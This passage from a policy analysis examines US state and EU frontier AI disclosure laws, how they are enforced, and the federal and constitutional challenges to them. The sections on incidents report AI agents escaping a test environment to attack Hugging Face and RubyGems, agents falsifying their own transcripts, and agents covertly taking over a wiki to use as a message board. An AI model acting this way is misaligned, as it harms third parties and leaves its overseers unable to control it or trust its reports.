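| Agency that receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and attorney general | AI Office |
| Highest main penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
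| Independent compliance audit | No | No | Yearly | No; outside model evaluations under the code |

The EU could fine a company with €10 billion in turnover up to €300 million. A $1 million penalty would be about 0.01% of that company's revenue, so it would probably worry more about a public finding that it had lied about safety.

The EU regulator also receives much that the public doesn't. Article 53 guarantees the public only a summary of the training content. The three state laws don't require that summary, but they do require large developers to publish frameworks and risk summaries, so researchers who want all of this information depend on both sets of laws.

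### Who supported and opposed the laws

Anthropic was the only major frontier developer on the California committee's list of supporters and opponents of SB 53; OpenAI, Google and Meta do not appear under their own names. Anthropic preferred a federal law but said AI was advancing too fast to wait for one. In its letter, it praised the bill for avoiding SB 1047's technical mandates and warned that without the bill, competition could lead companies to "dial back their own safety and disclosure programs".

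Encode Justice, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action sponsored the bill. Other AI safety groups, such as the Future of Life Institute and Redwood Research, supported it, along with labour unions and children's organisations. Many of these groups backed the bill even though it had lost its audit requirements and most of its penalties, presumably because they preferred a weak law to a second veto.

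The Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group opposed the bill. CalChamber, TechNet and the Computer and Communications Industry Association said they would oppose it unless legislators amended it further. The three argued that:

- small companies could also build dangerous models, so a revenue threshold was the wrong test
- reports to the state might expose trade secrets or security weaknesses to hackers
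- a $1 million penalty was too high for what might be a paperwork error
- companies should have at least 60 days to correct a violation.

Their first argument supports a broader law, while the others support a weaker one. The first is still a reasonable criticism, and Bommasani and colleagues had also cautioned against thresholds based on a company's size. The argument about paperwork is less convincing, because the law ties the penalty to the severity of the violation, up to a maximum of $1 million.

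In Illinois, Senate sponsor Mary Edly-Allen called SB 315 a bipartisan way to prevent a catastrophe, according to the Illinois Senate Democrats. House sponsor Daniel Didech compared it to the safety rules that followed the introduction of cars and air travel, the Daily Herald reported. Unlike those rules, which set standards for the product, SB 315 mostly lets developers set their own.

### Did the laws pass because companies already complied?

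CSIS concludes that the strictest state bills failed while modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. Legislators in California and New York made a similar point in their statutes, finding that major developers had already made publishing safety frameworks an industry best practice, but that not all of them gave consistent and sufficient information. In its letter, Anthropic named Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft as companies with similar approaches.

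California offers an unusually good comparison because the same governor considered two bills from the same senator, a year apart, with the same computing threshold. Newsom vetoed the one that regulated how companies handled dangerous models and signed the one that mostly required them to publish what they were doing. Existing practice was not the only difference between the two years, because in the meantime he had also commissioned the expert report, which gave him a reason to accept a disclosure law.

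The explanation fits the duty to publish much better than the duty to report. Large developers were already publishing frameworks and system cards, but voluntary practice did not include mandatory incident reports or quarterly summaries to a state emergency office. The published documents also varied. CSIS cites a 2025 review by the Future of Life Institute in which only three of seven companies reported substantive testing for abilities linked to large-scale dangers such as bioterrorism. SB 53 requires the other four to describe their approach and exposes them to penalties if they misdescribe it, but it doesn't require them to test more thoroughly.

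Some requirements may have survived because they cost little, rather than because companies already met them. The two explanations are hard to separate, since complying with a law costs a company less when it already does what the law requires. Low cost would explain why legislators kept confidential summaries, which were new but short, and dropped audits, which were expensive. It also fits Colorado, where legislators kept cheap notices that most companies had not been sending.

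Some developers may also have wanted the law. A company that publishes its risk assessments bears the expense and embarrassment alone if its rivals publish nothing, so it gains when they have to publish too, as Anthropic argued. The trade associations' opposition suggests that this interest was not widely shared, or at least that companies didn't want their associations to act on it.

Illinois fits the claim least well, because it required yearly compliance audits, which were not standard practice and which California and New York had rejected. Its legislators had an easier task in one respect, since large developers already had to prepare frameworks for those two states. They also voted weeks after Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model because of its ability to find software vulnerabilities. CSIS says this episode increased White House concern about frontier AI, but whether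 it changed any votes in Illinois is unknown.

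## What frontier developers have disclosed under the new laws (2025–2026)

California's SB 53 has been in force for eleven months, and the EU's duties on general-purpose models for sixteen. New York's and Illinois's laws have not yet taken effect. Large developers have published safety frameworks, but outside reviewers have rated most of them poorly. Incident reporting is harder to judge because California keeps the reports confidential. The best-known incident of 2026, an attack by OpenAI's AI agents on another company, was not covered by California's reporting requirement.

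### The published frameworks

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect. OpenAI followed with a Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026, according to the website TensorFeed. Each company also kept an older voluntary policy, which it can revise at any time.

A company could limit what it is legally bound to do by keeping its voluntary policy separate from the compliance framework it publishes under SB 53. Suppose Larkfield, the hypothetical frontier developer, promises in its voluntary policy to have outsiders test every model for biological risks, but leaves this out of its framework. If it then skips a test, it has not broken the framework. The attorney general would have to argue instead that Larkfield had misled the public about the risk.

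A company can also weaken the compliance framework itself. SB 53 requires it to publish a justification for any "material modification", but the law does not define the term (DLA Piper, 2025). A developer could decide that a small change was immaterial and post the new text without comment. *Silent Revision* (2026) studies undisclosed changes to developers' frameworks.

It is unclear which companies have to publish. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* estimated that SB 53 covered five to eight companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. But it also said that no existing model had passed 10^26 operations, and the law covers only companies that have trained, or started training, a model above that threshold. Epoch AI later counted three models above the threshold, none of them from Anthropic. Anthropic has published a framework, so either it uses more computing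 than outsiders estimate or it published without clearly having to.

### How outside reviewers scored the developers

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in other dangerous industries, with results from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best practice from every other framework would have reached only 52%. The frameworks were mostly voluntary documents from before SB 53 took effect, so the scores are a baseline for judging the law. Nobody appears to have repeated the assessment on the frameworks written to comply with it.

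The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, has graded companies before and after the law took effect. Its *AI Safety Index* (2025) used 35 indicators in six areas and gave letter grades on the American university scale. Ten of the indicators concerned information sharing and four concerned safety frameworks. The last column of the table comes from the institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026).

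| Company | Overall, December 2025 | Safety framework | Information sharing | Rank, December 2025 | Rank, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | A- | 1 | 1 |
| OpenAI | C+ | C+ | B | 2 | Top three |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ | C | 3 | Top three |
| xAI | D | D+ | C | 4 | 7 |
| Meta | D | D+ | D- | 6 | 4 |

All the leading companies except Google DeepMind scored higher for sharing information than for the frameworks they shared. SB 53 deals mainly with information sharing.

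The index offers little evidence that the law has made companies more open. Meta rose two places, but it had already published a new framework by December 2025. xAI fell three places in its first months under SB 53, although it is, by Epoch AI's estimates, one of the companies the law most clearly covers. The index also grades things the law doesn't regulate, so a company's rank can change for reasons unrelated to the law.

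The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford and other universities, covers more of what companies keep to themselves, such as their training data and the computing they use. Its average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, though the two averages aren't strictly comparable because the researchers added companies and changed some indicators. In 2025, IBM scored 95 and xAI 14. That edition came out weeks before SB 53 took effect. Even a well-enforced SB 53 might not raise the average much, because it doesn't require companies to disclose their training data or computing.

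### Incident reports in California

California's Office of Emergency Services does not appear to have published how many incident reports it has received. Its first anonymised summary is due from January 2027. Outsiders cannot use the state's public records law to obtain the reports themselves, which are exempt (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025).

Each report also contains little information. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a research organisation, lists the required contents in recommendations published alongside its *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*. A developer has to date the incident, explain why it is reportable, say whether the company was using the model internally and describe the incident briefly in plain language. SB 53 does not authorise the office to demand a technical investigation or a follow-up report. The office can share a report with the governor, legislators,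 federal agencies and appropriate state agencies, but not with another developer whose models might have the same fault.

#### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities when AI agents escaped the test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models. About 1,200 agents were involved, 700 of them in the attack, according to LawAI. The attack lasted roughly two and a half days. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it days later.

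The state said the attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The law requires developers to report a loss of control only if someone dies or is injured, and no one was hurt in the attack. Some of the agents had also falsified their own transcripts. Developers must report deception by a model even if it injures no one, but only if it shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. LawAI thinks no developer can make that judgement with confidence.

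The training compute threshold is another possible reason SB 53 did not apply. The law's reporting duty covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and public data doesn't show whether the internal model mainly responsible exceeded that threshold.

State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both California bills, told Pho's publication that Newsom should have accepted the stricter one. In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed, according to Constantin's *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (2026). Newsom then ordered state agencies to recommend amendments, including a definition of reportable incidents that covers a loss of control like this one. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight in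 November.

LawAI proposes making certain events reportable as soon as they happen, whether or not anyone is hurt. These include the theft of unreleased model weights, a model's evasion of its developer's controls, and a cyberattack that a model carries out by itself. A developer would find it harder to deny that one of these had happened than to deny that a risk had "materially" increased. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, also concludes that California needs to ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

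### Incident reports in the EU

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the EU's AI Office. LawAI argues that this was partly luck, because the EU's reporting duty depends on a definition that fits the incident badly.

Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to report "serious incidents". The act defines these only for AI systems, meaning finished products built on a model, because legislators added the rules on models late and did not adapt the definition. An incident is serious if it leads to one of four results:

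- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

Harm to property is the only category of harm that plausibly fits the Hugging Face attack, but "property" seems to mean physical objects here, so on a literal reading OpenAI had nothing to report.

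The Commission has a broader reading. Its guidelines include "serious cybersecurity breaches" related to a model, as does the voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI signed. The guidelines give the example of a model copying its own weights out of a secure environment, which implies that the model can be the attacker as well as the target. Neither document binds a court, but the Commission alone enforces these rules and has said it will follow its own reading.

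It is also unclear whether the act covers models that a company uses only internally, since it mainly covers models on the EU market. OpenAI never meant to release the model mainly responsible for the attack. However, agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released on July 9 while the incident was under way, also took part. The definition covers incidents to which a model leads "directly or indirectly", so Sol's part in the attack could bring the whole incident under the act. If only internal models had been involved, OpenAI would have had a stronger case for staying silent.

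#### Did anyone have to report the RubyGems attack?

RubyGems is a registry where programmers share Ruby code. In May 2026 someone flooded it with hundreds of malicious packages over two days, as Risky Bulletin's *RubyGems disables sign-ups after attack on staff* reported at the time. The code tried to steal data from the people who run the registry. It later emerged that OpenAI's agents had uploaded the packages. OpenAI did not report this to the AI Office.

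| Rules | Closest condition | Was a report due? |
|---|---|---|
| California | Loss of control that injures someone, or deception that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | Probably not |
| New York and Illinois | None yet; both laws start in January 2027 | No |
| EU AI Act, read literally | Serious harm to property | Probably not |
| EU guidelines and code of practice | A serious cybersecurity breach related to the model | Arguably, within five days |

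The attack fell far short of California's thresholds of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and no one reported any injuries. OpenAI would have had to report it only if the agents had deceived the company in a way that revealed a much greater danger, and the public facts don't establish that. New York copied most of California's definitions, so the result under its law would probably be the same in 2027.

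Under EU law, the answer depends on whether the incident was "serious". Trying to steal login details from a registry many programmers rely on is a cybersecurity breach in the ordinary sense, but it isn't clear how much the agents obtained. The answer also depends on whether any of the models was on the EU market.

LawAI thinks this legal uncertainty may partly explain OpenAI's silence. OpenAI may also have considered the incident minor, or discovered its agents' role late. The uncertainty affects other cases too. OpenAI has not said whether it told the AI Office about a June 2026 breach of an Australian government health portal. Its agents also took over a German wiki site and used it as a message board. According to *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026), OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters reported it.

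### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public accusation under SB 53 came in February 2026, five weeks after the law took effect. OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the company's first to reach the "high" risk level for cybersecurity. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required safeguards at that level to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place before release (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

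OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. In its view, the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cyber risk with "long-range autonomy", the ability to work independently for long periods. It said that its tests and internal experts had found no such ability in GPT-5.3-Codex. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report published with the model.

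The Midas Project doubted that OpenAI could show the model lacked this autonomy, since an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led benchmarks for completing tasks independently. OpenAI admits it has no definitive test for autonomy and relies on proxy measures. Nathan Calvin of Encode, which co-sponsored SB 53, said the framework did not look ambiguous to him.

OpenAI's defense is weakest on timing, because if it thought the framework was unclear, it could have revised the text before releasing a model whose compliance depended on how the text was read. But a court would have to decide what OpenAI's wording required, and SB 53 does not make developers write precise commitments, so a vague framework is easier to defend than a clear one.

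Attorney General Rob Bonta's office said it was committed to enforcing the law but would not confirm or deny an investigation. No penalty under SB 53 has become public since then. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) had predicted that enforcement would depend on the media, whistleblowers and the attorney general's own suspicions, because the law includes no systematic check. The Midas Project found its evidence by comparing two public documents, so it could not have found a violation that only OpenAI's internal records revealed.

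### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

California Attorney General Bonta's office opened an investigation after the Hugging Face attack and had served OpenAI with a subpoena by early October, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. The office sued OpenAI on November 16. The Attorney General's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public by testing advanced models without adequate safeguards.

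The complaint's caption cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. The unfair competition law also covers business practices that violate other statutes, so Bonta may still be able to use SB 53. But the older laws suit his accusations better, because SB 53's ban on misleading statements mainly concerns catastrophic risk, whereas a company can break the unfair competition law by misleading people about ordinary security.

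According to the California Attorney General, OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and answered subpoenas with little more than public material and redacted messages. No court has yet tested these allegations. OpenAI's spokesperson said the suit singles the company out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*).

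If the figure is right, OpenAI lost control of its agents many more times than the handful the public had heard about. It gave the number to a prosecutor who was already investigating it, after a victim had noticed an attack. Some of the 80 cases may have been trivial. Without descriptions of them, nobody outside OpenAI and Bonta's office can tell how many were like the Hugging Face incident.

### What developers redact

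SB 53 lets developers redact trade secrets and sensitive security information. A November 2026 case shows how much such redactions could remove from a disclosure, although it involved a voluntary assessment that SB 53 does not require.

METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, had access to Anthropic's internal data. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, probably in large part because AI was helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up too.

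The reason is plausible, since a method that doubles the pace of research would be valuable to a competitor. It might also fit SB 53's exceptions for trade secrets and public safety. But the evidence that would best support METR's conclusion is also the most worth hiding from rivals, so readers have to rely largely on METR's judgement. They can have some confidence in it, because METR saw the unredacted material and was willing to criticise Anthropic, saying in a separate review that the company's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

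Readers of an ordinary SB 53 report have no such intermediary, because the developer must keep the unredacted text but doesn't have to show it to an outside evaluator. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) acknowledges that a developer could understate its risks if nobody can check, but argues that the incentive to mislead is weak because a written record can be used against the company later. That deterrent works only if the truth eventually comes out, as it did when Hugging Face noticed the attack.

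### Who uses the disclosures

A small group regularly reads the public documents. The Midas Project used a framework and a safety report to accuse a company of breaking the law. The Future of Life Institute grades developers, and academics score the developers' frameworks and track revisions. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* also names investors and companies that build on the models as possible users, but there is little public evidence that either has acted on the documents.

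State attorneys general have been the most powerful users of information about incidents. In August, Iowa's attorney general and counterparts from other states wrote to OpenAI about its failure to check that its test environment was secure (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* puts the coalition at 15 states. But they were responding to an attack that OpenAI had disclosed even though SB 53 did not require it to. OpenAI and two independent firms published technical reports on the attack later that month, and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, found that the company had still not disclosed some matters.

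Only officials see the confidential filings. California's emergency office can't publish the quarterly summaries, watchdog groups can't obtain them, and the state has not shown what the office does with them. Community groups could use mortgage data to oppose a bank's merger before a regulator. The Midas Project has no comparable procedure, because only the attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53.

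## Federal and court challenges to state disclosure laws (2025–2026)

Congress or a federal court could override the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois. Since 2025, Republicans in Congress have tried to suspend state AI laws, President Trump has told federal agencies to challenge them, and xAI has sued to avoid describing its training data under California's AB 2013. None of these efforts has ended a state frontier law. The more serious threat now is bills in Congress that would replace the state laws with federal duties, some of which are stricter.

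### The 99–1 vote against a moratorium

In 2025 the House passed a budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. The Senate can pass such a bill by a simple majority, without the 60 votes most bills need to overcome a filibuster. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) describes the moratorium as covering state laws that limited, restricted or regulated AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. It would have blocked both Colorado's act and AB 2013 without requiring developers to make any federal disclosures in their place.

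Senator Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, sponsored the Senate version. Some Republicans thought their own states had good AI laws, and others objected that the provision put popular internet grants at risk, according to Axios (2025). Republican opponents also worried about deepfakes, jobs and the rights of state governments, according to The Markup (2025). State legislators from all 50 states, 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors also opposed the provision, according to Inside Privacy.

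Cruz offered Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee a compromise that would have shortened the moratorium to five years and exempted some state laws. She accepted, then changed her mind and proposed removing the moratorium. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it on July 1, 2025.

The vote count exaggerates how many senators opposed preemption. Once the compromise collapsed, the moratorium was going to lose anyway, and even Cruz voted to remove it. By November, Republican lawmakers were again circulating language to block enforcement of state AI laws (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*).

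### Trump's December 2025 order

On December 11, 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which calls for a "minimally burdensome" national standard and, until Congress passes one, for action against the "most onerous and excessive" state laws. The table is based on the text published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

| Who must act | Instruction | Deadline |
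|---|---|---|
| Attorney General | Create a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws | January 10, 2026 |
| Commerce Department | Publish a list of onerous state laws | March 11, 2026 |
| Commerce Department | Deny states with listed laws part of their federal broadband money, as far as the law allows | March 11, 2026 |
| All agencies | Consider tying other grants to states' AI laws | None |
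| Federal Communications Commission (FCC) | Start deciding whether to adopt a federal disclosure standard that preempts conflicting state laws | 90 days after the Commerce list |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Explain when federal consumer law preempts state laws that alter an AI model's truthful outputs | March 11, 2026 |
| White House advisers | Draft a preemption law for Congress | None |

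Two of these instructions directly concern disclosure. The Commerce list must identify laws that may violate the First Amendment by forcing companies to disclose information, and the FCC must consider a federal substitute for state reporting duties. The broadband condition and the FCC's deadline both depend on the Commerce list.

The grant conditions could weaken a law without a court ruling. An agency could offer a state money in return for a binding promise not to enforce its AI law while the grant lasts. The statute would remain law, but companies could ignore it until the grant ended. However, an agency can add such a condition only if Congress has given it the authority to do so, and a state that refused could challenge the condition in court.

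The Justice Department has intervened against a state AI law at least once, in xAI's suit against Colorado. In March 2026 the White House published its ideas for legislation. According to Biometric Update, the White House argued that states should not regulate AI development because it is "an inherently interstate phenomenon" that affects foreign policy and national security. Under the proposal, states would keep their general fraud and consumer protection laws and would still control how their own agencies use AI.

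#### Why the order cannot override a state law by itself

The US Constitution makes three kinds of federal law supreme over state law: the Constitution itself, treaties and laws that Congress passes. Congress can expressly preempt a state law. A court can also find preemption if a company can't obey both the state and federal laws, if the state law obstructs the federal law's purpose, or if Congress has regulated a subject so fully that it left no room for the states.

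Trump's order instructs federal officials but gives them no new powers over states. Trump partly acknowledges this by saying that his administration must work with Congress on a national standard. The FCC regulates broadcasting and telecommunications, and no statute expressly lets it set disclosure rules for AI models. To displace a state law, the commission would have to start a proceeding, adopt a final rule, and then persuade a court that it had the authority.

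The order also suggests that the task force argue that some state laws unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce. That argument has been harder to win since National Pork Producers Council v. Ross (2023), in which the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs, although most of the affected farms were in other states. Under Ross, a state law isn't invalid merely because it affects companies elsewhere. SB 53 also treats California companies the same as out-of-state ones, which helps California's defense.

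#### The FTC's proposed policy statement

The FTC published its proposal on July 1, 2026, almost four months late, and took comments until July 31. The proposal relies on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. According to Arnold & Porter (2026), the commission would pursue companies that distort their systems' outputs to serve undisclosed aims instead of what users ask for or reasonably expect. Steptoe notes that this could include changes a company makes to comply with a state AI law.

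Suppose a state required Northfield to adjust Sift's scores so that men and women got interviews at similar rates. A hospital that didn't know about the adjustment might think the scores were Sift's best prediction of who would do the job well. The FTC could then call the scores deceptive and argue that federal law overrides the state's requirement.

But Northfield could avoid deceiving the hospital by telling it about the adjustment, which would also weaken the claim that Northfield can't obey both laws. The theory is even weaker against a law that only requires disclosure. Publishing a summary of Sift's training data doesn't change any applicant's score, so it is hard to see how doing so could mislead a customer.

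The FTC (2026) used Colorado's act as its example, calling it "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". By then Polis had signed the repeal of the act's duty to prevent discrimination. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, asked the commission to withdraw the proposed policy statement. EFF (2026) argued that the FTC can't preempt state AI laws that Congress has not displaced, and that the proposal would have a federal agency judge which AI outputs were accurate enough to publish. EFF's preemption argument is strong because a policy statement is guidance on how the FTC plans to use its existing powers, and a court is free to disagree with it.

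### When a state can make a company speak

The First Amendment restricts laws that force people to speak as well as laws that silence them, and companies have this protection too. A court considering a disclosure law works through roughly these steps:

1. It asks whether the law compels speech at all. A rule that mainly governs conduct, such as a duty to lock up model weights, usually raises no speech problem.
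2. If the law does compel speech, the court asks whether the speech is commercial, meaning roughly that it concerns a product or service the company is offering.
3. If the speech is commercial, factual and uncontroversial, the court applies the lenient Zauderer test.
4. If the speech is commercial but fails one of those conditions, the state must usually show that the law directly advances a substantial interest and isn't much broader than necessary.
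5. If the speech isn't commercial, the court normally applies strict scrutiny. The state must show a compelling interest and a law narrowly tailored to it, and few laws pass.

The lenient test comes from Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel, a 1985 Supreme Court case. Philip Zauderer, an Ohio lawyer, advertised to women injured by a contraceptive device. He promised they would owe no legal fees if they lost, but didn't mention that they might owe court costs. Ohio reprimanded him partly for this omission, and the Court upheld that part of the reprimand. A state can require such a disclosure if it is reasonably related to preventing deception and isn't unjustified or unduly burdensome. Some appeals courts, including the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, also accept other goals, such as public health.

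The test applies only to "factual" and "uncontroversial" disclosures. In 2018 the Supreme Court refused to apply it to a California law that made pregnancy clinics post a notice about state-funded abortions. The notice was accurate, but it described the state's services rather than the clinics' own, and abortion was a controversial subject.

#### X Corp. v. Bonta

The most important precedent for AI companies in California involves social media. A 2022 law, AB 587, required large platforms to post their terms of service and report twice a year to the attorney general, who would publish the reports. Platforms had to state whether their terms defined categories such as hate speech, extremism and disinformation, and provide any definitions. They also had to explain how they moderated such posts and report how many they had acted on. X Corp., which runs the social network X, sued.

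The trial judge applied Zauderer and refused to block the law. In September 2024 the Ninth Circuit reversed him on the reports about these categories. It held that the reports weren't commercial speech because they went well beyond describing the terms of a service and made a company reveal its views on politically charged subjects. The court therefore applied strict scrutiny and found that the law required more than California needed. For instance, the state could have informed users by asking platforms whether they moderated a category, without making them define it.

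In February 2025 California settled and agreed not to enforce the parts of the law that required companies to report on and explain their judgements. Platforms still have to post their terms of service, which is a plain factual disclosure.

### xAI's challenge to the training data law

Since January 1, 2026, AB 2013 has required developers to summarize their training data. The summaries must cover twelve topics (Chambers and Partners, *Trade Secrets 2026*, 2026), including where the data came from, roughly how much there is, whether it includes copyrighted or personal information, and when the developer collected it.

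xAI sued on December 29, 2025, three days before the law took effect. It called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). IAPP (2026) lists claims under three constitutional amendments:

- First Amendment: the law compels speech.
- Fifth Amendment: the government takes xAI's property without payment if it forces the company to reveal trade secrets.
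- Fourteenth Amendment: the law is too vague for xAI to know what it must disclose.

The trade secret claim has some precedent. In 2002 a federal appeals court in Boston struck down a Massachusetts law that made tobacco companies reveal the ingredients of each cigarette brand, because publishing the lists could destroy valuable secrets. But AB 2013 requires less detail. A developer could write that it used public web pages and licensed news archives from 2015 to 2025, and competitors would learn little from that. If the state required the name of every archive and its share of the training data, the summary would be more useful, but xAI's objection would be stronger.

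On March 4, 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continued, finding that xAI had not shown it was likely to win (PPC Land, 2026). The ruling does not settle whether the law is constitutional, because a company seeking this kind of early order has to meet a demanding standard (Jones Walker, 2026). xAI could still win with better evidence about what its competitors would learn.

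xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit and told it in May that the ruling was "flawed from top to bottom", according to Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*. Supporters of the law filed briefs in July. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026) represents 28 scholars and civil society groups as well as the organisation itself. Another came from the Knight First Amendment Institute, which defends free speech in court and might have been expected to distrust compelled disclosure. It argued that governments should have substantial leeway to require accurate, useful information about commercial products.

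CAIDP, an advocacy group that supports the law, reports in *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026) that Anthropic and OpenAI were already working to comply and that the appeals court was likely to rule later in 2026. The court does not appear to have ruled yet, so California can still enforce the law.

### Which frontier duties are most exposed

A ruling on AB 2013 would guide courts on the frontier laws, but those laws require several kinds of speech, so a court could uphold some requirements and block others.

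The requirement to publish basic facts in a release report looks safest. Larkfield would have to publish its model's release date, languages and intended uses, which are all facts about its own product. Bans on misleading statements are also fairly safe, because the First Amendment gives little protection to false claims about a product. California's ban also exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, which makes it safer.

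Incident reports are probably safe too, because they describe events that have already happened, and companies in many industries have to report accidents to regulators. The weakest part is the duty to report a model's deception if it shows a "materially" higher catastrophic risk, since Larkfield would have to judge the risk as well as describe what happened.

The published frameworks and risk assessments are the most exposed to legal challenge. Larkfield has to explain which test results would make it consider a model dangerous and how likely its precautions are to work. Experts disagree about both, so a court might decide that its explanations aren't "purely factual and uncontroversial".

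In August 2024, the Ninth Circuit ruled on a similar duty in NetChoice v. Bonta. It held that California probably could not make online businesses write assessments of how their services might expose children to harmful content, even if the assessments stayed confidential. If a court extended that reasoning, even SB 53's confidential summaries of internal use could be at risk.

California would have good grounds to distinguish SB 53 from the children's law, which required companies to judge whether lawful speech was harmful and to plan how to reduce children's exposure to it. SB 53 concerns mass deaths, cyberattacks and loss of control over a model, and it lets developers choose their own risk thresholds without having to adopt the state's view of what is dangerous. Preventing mass deaths is clearly a compelling interest, so even under strict scrutiny the argument would be about whether the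 state could achieve it with less compelled speech.

Trade secret claims would be weaker against SB 53 than against AB 2013, because SB 53 lets developers redact trade secrets. Illinois's audit requirement raises a compelled speech problem because, besides letting an auditor inspect its records, which is conduct, a developer must publish the auditor's report, including any criticism the developer disputes. New York and Illinois are outside the Ninth Circuit, so courts there could reach different conclusions about similar wording.

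### Federal bills that would replace state disclosures

#### The June 2026 draft

In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have barred states for three years from enforcing laws that specifically regulate the development of an AI model, but still let them regulate how companies offer and use AI after release. The Future of Privacy Forum expects the ban to affect SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 most, and warns that many state laws don't clearly separate development from use.

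Trahan's office expected the ban to cover AB 2013 and part of SB 942, a California law on identifying AI-generated content, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The draft would have replaced the frontier laws with close federal equivalents, including published frameworks, release reports and incident reports to CAISI. The release reports, as Future of Privacy Forum describes them, would not have covered training data, so Californians would have lost AB 2013's summaries without an equivalent.

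Some of the federal duties were stricter than the state ones. Large developers would have had to hire a licensed verification organisation within a year, and every six months after that, to judge whether their precautions were adequate. An Illinois auditor only checks whether a developer followed its own framework and the law. Developers would also have had to report a loss of control even if it had injured no one, but they would not have had to report deception by a model.

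LawAI called the draft the best attempt so far at a federal framework, but said Congress should not pass it without narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers.

#### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan introduced a revised bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors. The bill's preemption clause is narrower than the draft's but has no end date. It covers disclosure by developers, outside audits and incident reporting, all related to catastrophic risk. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office says the clause is aimed at statutes such as SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315.

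AB 2013 would probably survive this version, because its summaries are more useful to the general public and copyright owners than to anyone assessing catastrophic risk. California's lawsuit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack could probably also continue, because the bill preserves general laws that don't target AI developers.

The text published by the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) bars states from enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers in the three subjects, but doesn't define "new". California could argue that a duty in SB 53 isn't new if the federal law contains the same one. The sponsors' summary supports the opposite reading, and a court would have to decide. A later amendment widening SB 53's definition of an incident would be easier to challenge.

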